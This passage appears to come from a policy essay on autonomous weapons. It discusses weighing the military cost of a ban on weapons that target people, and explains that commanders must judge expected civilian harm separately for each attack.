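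Dignity is harder to treat as a fixed limit because states don't agree on what it requires. Some want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, while others see no need for new rules. An assessor can't settle this, but can run the comparison once with the ban and once without it. The difference between the results is the military disadvantage the ban would create. A government that believes in the ban should still want to know this, because it can then train and equip its forces to fight without these weapons. If it discovers the disadvantage only in wartime, it may drop the ban at once.

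The law also requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, but they must do so separately for each attack. The 40 mistaken attacks left in the worked example are therefore a forecast rather than a quota. A commander who expects excessive civilian harm from the next attack must call it off, even if the force has made only three mistakes so far.
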